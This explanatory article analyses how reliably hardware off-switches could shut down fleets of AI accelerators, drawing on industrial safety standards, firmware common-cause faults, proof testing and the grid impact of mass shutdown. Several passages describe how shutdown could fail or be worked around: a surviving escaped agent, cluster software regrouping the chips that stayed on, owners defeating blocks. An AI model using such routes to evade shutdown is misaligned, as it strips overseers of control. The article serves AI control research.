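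Designers could let a chip keep working when one block halts. A chip would then have to lose two or more blocks to stop working, which would happen to only about five chips in the first year. But an attacker who can defeat each block with 99.9% reliability would unlock about one chip in 2,000 instead of one in 22,000. The tradeoff seems good for the owner of a large cluster and acceptable for the authority, but each further block that the chip can do without makes the attack easier.

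### One flaw in every chip

All these sums multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the faults are independent. Engineers often allow for shared faults with a beta factor, β, the fraction of failures that hit both switches together. For two switches in series, each with a chance p of failing on demand, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at one in a thousand and β at 5%, that is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million. Independent switches would give one in a million. On average, five chips in the fleet would still be running instead of 0.1, nearly all because of shared faults. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) includes a method for estimating common-cause failures in its guidance on electronic safety systems.

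A flaw in shared firmware is worse than independent faults because it can affect every chip in the fleet. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firmware contains a mistake that makes every chip ignore a shutdown order. The average number of chips left running is still 100, as with independent faults, but either all 100,000 keep running or none do.

Adding more switches doesn't protect against a firmware mistake if they all depend on the same firmware. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on one chip, and a fleet could similarly run two separately written versions of the firmware, each on half the chips. If each version independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of losing control of the whole fleet would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the chance of losing control of at least half of it would roughly double, to two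 in a thousand.

Shared mistakes can also cause false trips. If a counter in the licence-checking code overflowed after a certain number of days, every chip that had started on the same day would stop at the same moment. Operators could test new firmware on 1% of the chips first, which would catch a flaw that appears within hours, but not one that takes a year to appear unless the trial lasted that long.

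### How many chips have to stop

Whether 100 surviving chips matter depends on the job. Against large training runs, even a fairly unreliable switch would be enough. In synchronous training, the chips exchange results at every step, so the whole run stalls when a few drop out. The owner can restart it on the remaining chips, but a run that takes 100 days on 100,000 chips would take about 274 years on 100. If the switches failed on one chip in ten, the run would still take nearly three years.

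Fault-tolerant training makes partial shutdowns less effective. To stall the run in Meta's system, an authority would have to stop at least one chip in each of the twelve replicas. A shutdown that reached 99.9% of the chips would easily do so, but one that missed a building might leave a replica running.

Inference is harder to stop completely because separate copies of a model can run independently. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, fits in the memory of a single NVIDIA B200, so the 100 surviving chips could run 100 copies.

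A model that needs eight chips would be much easier to stop, at least initially. If faults are independent, the chance that all eight chips in a given group fail to switch off is 10⁻²⁴. But the operator, or software that can manage the cluster, could form new groups from the chips that stayed on. Only about three of the cluster's roughly 1,400 racks of 72 chips would contain more than one such chip, so the new groups would have to communicate over the slower links between racks. This would slow the model but probably not stop it.

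If the danger is an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control, one working copy may be enough to cause harm, so no realistic failure rate for a single kind of switch is low enough. A second method has to find the chips that are still running. After the shutdown order, the operator could look for racks that still draw more power than they should and open their breakers. If the breakers also failed once in a thousand times, for unrelated reasons, the expected number of running chips would fall from 100 to 0.1. This requires a cooperative operator and power readings precise enough to detect one working chip among 71 stopped ones.

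### The benchmark from industrial safety

Makers of industrial safety equipment have long had to design switches that may sit unused for years and then must work. Their main standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the ranges below for functions needed at most once a year. The last column applies them to the fleet.

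| Level | Average chance of failure on demand | Chips of 100,000 still running |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 |

A switch that fails one time in a thousand, as assumed here, is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Even switches that met the highest level would usually leave a few chips running, because the standard rates a single safety function and the fleet has 100,000 switches.

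The closest industrial counterpart to a power-gated off-switch is safe torque off, a function that uses transistors to stop a motor. The motor's drive first converts the mains supply to direct current. Six semiconductor switches then turn this into the changing voltages the motor needs, according to the drive manufacturer NORD. Safe torque off blocks the pulses that operate those switches, and it does so through two channels with built-in diagnostics, according to SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept*. Without the pulses, the motor has no rotating magnetic field, so it coasts to a stop.

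SEW-EURODRIVE's *Characteristic safety values STO* rates the function at SIL 3, with 2.5 dangerous failures per billion hours and a service life of 20 years. The rating drops to SIL 2 if the installer wires only one pole of the control input. In ABB's drives, diagnostics compare the two channels and trip the drive if the channels disagree, so a fault in one shows up before anyone has to rely on the other. The technique is mature enough that the research institute of Germany's accident insurers has published a third edition of its guide, *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019).

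Safe torque off therefore shows that semiconductors can form a highly reliable off-switch without a mechanical contact. But a motor is easier to turn off reliably than a chip, because it keeps turning only if the transistors switch on and off in the right pattern, which a transistor stuck closed can't produce. Even if several transistors fail in a drive with a permanent-magnet motor, the shaft turns through a limited angle at most, according to *The Safe torque off function*, part of an ABB manual. A chip runs on direct current, which a power switch stuck closed would keep supplying.

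The voltage regulator is a better match for safe torque off than the switch on the die because, like a motor drive, it delivers power only while its transistors keep switching. If the regulator's input transistor stuck closed, the chip could receive far more than 0.8 volts, which would probably trigger a protective cut-out or destroy the chip. Either result would stop the computation, though a destroyed chip would be expensive to replace.

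Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* explains that safe torque off removes power from the motor but not from the drive's direct-current supply. Isolating the drive therefore requires a separate switch. An accelerator with its arithmetic units off and its control logic on would likewise still be partly powered.

**Proof tests.** A switch that has stuck closed looks healthy until someone tries to open it. Proof tests exist to find such hidden faults, and the time between them largely determines the chance of failure on demand. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and tests come at intervals of T, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average, so

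average chance of failure ≈ λT / 2

ABB's figures for one of its drives fit this formula well. For 2.68 dangerous failures per billion hours and a test every five years, the formula gives 59 in a million, and ABB lists 56. For a test every two years, ABB lists 22 in a million, so its figure falls almost exactly in proportion to the interval.

For an accelerator, the formula shows how much testing could compensate for mediocre hardware. To keep the chance of failure at one in a thousand, a switch that nobody tests during a five-year life must develop a hidden fault no more than once every 2,500 years on average. With monthly tests, it could develop one about every 42 years and still meet the same target.

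The tests have to find the faults, though. PR electronics, which makes safety components, lists test coverage, the test interval and the length of service among the important variables. Suppose the monthly tests catch 90% of faults and the other 10% stay hidden for the whole five years. The average chance of failure rises to 0.7%, and about 690 chips keep running instead of 100. A test that opens the switch on an idle block could easily miss that last 10%, such as a switch that opens at low current but not at full load.

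To match safe torque off, an accelerator switch would need two separate channels that check each other, measured failure rates, an analysis of what could make both channels fail at once, and an independent assessment of the firmware. It would also need tests where the switch cuts power to a chip at full load, with checks afterward that the switch and the circuits around it still work.

A large fleet makes it easy to measure how often individual switches fail. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they tested 100,000 chips once and every chip stopped, they could put the chance below about three in 100,000. But if the chips all run the same firmware under the same conditions, the test is close to a single trial of the firmware. Only varied conditions, long trials and examination of the code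 can provide evidence about shared flaws. A SIL rating covers accidental faults and mistakes, but not deliberate attempts by the owner to make the switch fail.

An off-switch for accelerators is far from meeting this standard. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. The rating reflects the most advanced work Ansari reviewed, so none of that work can have tested such a switch on a running accelerator. The nearest evidence comes from simulations, ordinary power gates that open on idle blocks, and other industries.

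### What happens to the grid when the chips stop

A perfectly reliable fleet-wide switch would create a different problem for the electricity grid, which has to balance generation and demand continuously. If a large load suddenly disappears, generators briefly produce too much power, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise.

Something similar has already happened on the power grid. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in the eastern United States. The line's automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect it, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. *Incident Review*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The utilities' equipment did not disconnect any of it. Many data centres had controls that counted voltage dips and typically switched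 the building to backup power after three in a minute, where it stayed until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz from the normal 60, and the voltage to 7% above its nominal value. Operators had to disconnect equipment that supports the voltage, but NERC found no danger to the grid. The event is a good guide to what a mass shutdown would do to the grid, but it didn't shut down the computing, because the data centres switched to batteries and generators.

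It was also a real common-cause failure. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, but companies had copied reference designs from campus to campus, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". Accelerators with identical firmware would have the same weakness.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia switched to backup power after a single line failed. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, 2,970 megawatts switched first, which raised the voltage and caused more load to switch. PJM brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

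One cluster is too small to cause an event of that size. At the 3.4 kilowatts per GPU that AMD's Helios rack uses, 100,000 chips draw 340 megawatts, less than a quarter of the load the grid lost in July 2024. A national order could switch off enough chips to cause such an event, especially in Texas, which has its own grid. *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, gives 3,200 megawatts as the largest loss of load at which the frequency there would remain stable. About 940,000 chips would draw that much at the Helios rack's power per GPU.

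The choice between power gating and logic gating hardly matters to the grid. An idle H100 draws about a tenth of its full power, so stopping its clocks removes most of the load even if the voltage stays on. The timing of the shutdown matters much more. Spreading a 3,200-megawatt shutdown over ten minutes would cut the load by 320 megawatts a minute, which gives generators time to respond but lets some chips run for ten minutes longer. An authority could stop the most dangerous cluster immediately and the others in stages.

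Expiring licences could stagger the shutdown automatically. Suppose licences last 12 hours and each chip requests a new one when six hours remain. If the authority stops issuing them, and the chips made their last requests at random times, they shut down over six hours. A 3,200-megawatt load would then fall by only about 9 megawatts a minute. But if every chip received its licence at midnight, they would all stop at noon. Restarts need staggering too, since NERC considers how fast large loads return just as critical as how fast generators change their output.

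Regulators are now writing rules for such loads. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert from May, recommends seven actions but does not require them. Planners should identify events in which the combined loss of computing load would breach their limits, including reductions that customers start themselves. A government's shutdown order would fit that description. Planners should also collect the fastest rates at which each site's demand can rise and fall, and grid operators should set up direct communication with the sites. The alert also recommends testing new facilities at full load and no load, where possible, with the computers installed and running. An operator could use the off-switch to go from full load to no load, which would test the switch at full load without a separate interruption.

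Binding rules will take longer. In July, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file its first standards by December 31 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts on lines of 100,000 volts or more. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM expects rules to follow in 2027 on how large a disturbance data centres must tolerate without disconnecting. Such rules would prevent accidental disconnections, so any plan to disconnect data centres deliberately would need to be compatible with them.

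### Chips that have no switch

A switch on the die can't stop the chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in security hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the hardware. Adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. The new generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous one uncompetitive, based on an analysis by Epoch AI. If work began now, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034, or later if growth in computing power slowed.

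Petrie and Aarne had hoped their system would be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. Ansari judges that hardware off-switches are still at the research and development stage, so many of those data centres will probably use chips that lack them. Security hardware that fits onto existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but an owner could remove it more easily.

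"Displaced" also means only that the old chips are no longer useful for developing the most advanced models. They can still run existing ones. If total computing power doubled every year, every new chip had a switch and nobody scrapped an old one, an eighth of all computing power would still have no switch after three years. After ten years, that share would fall to about one in a thousand, the failure rate assumed for the switches themselves. Until then, chips without a switch would account for more computing power than chips whose switches fail, and stopping the older chips would take a breaker or a firmware licence.
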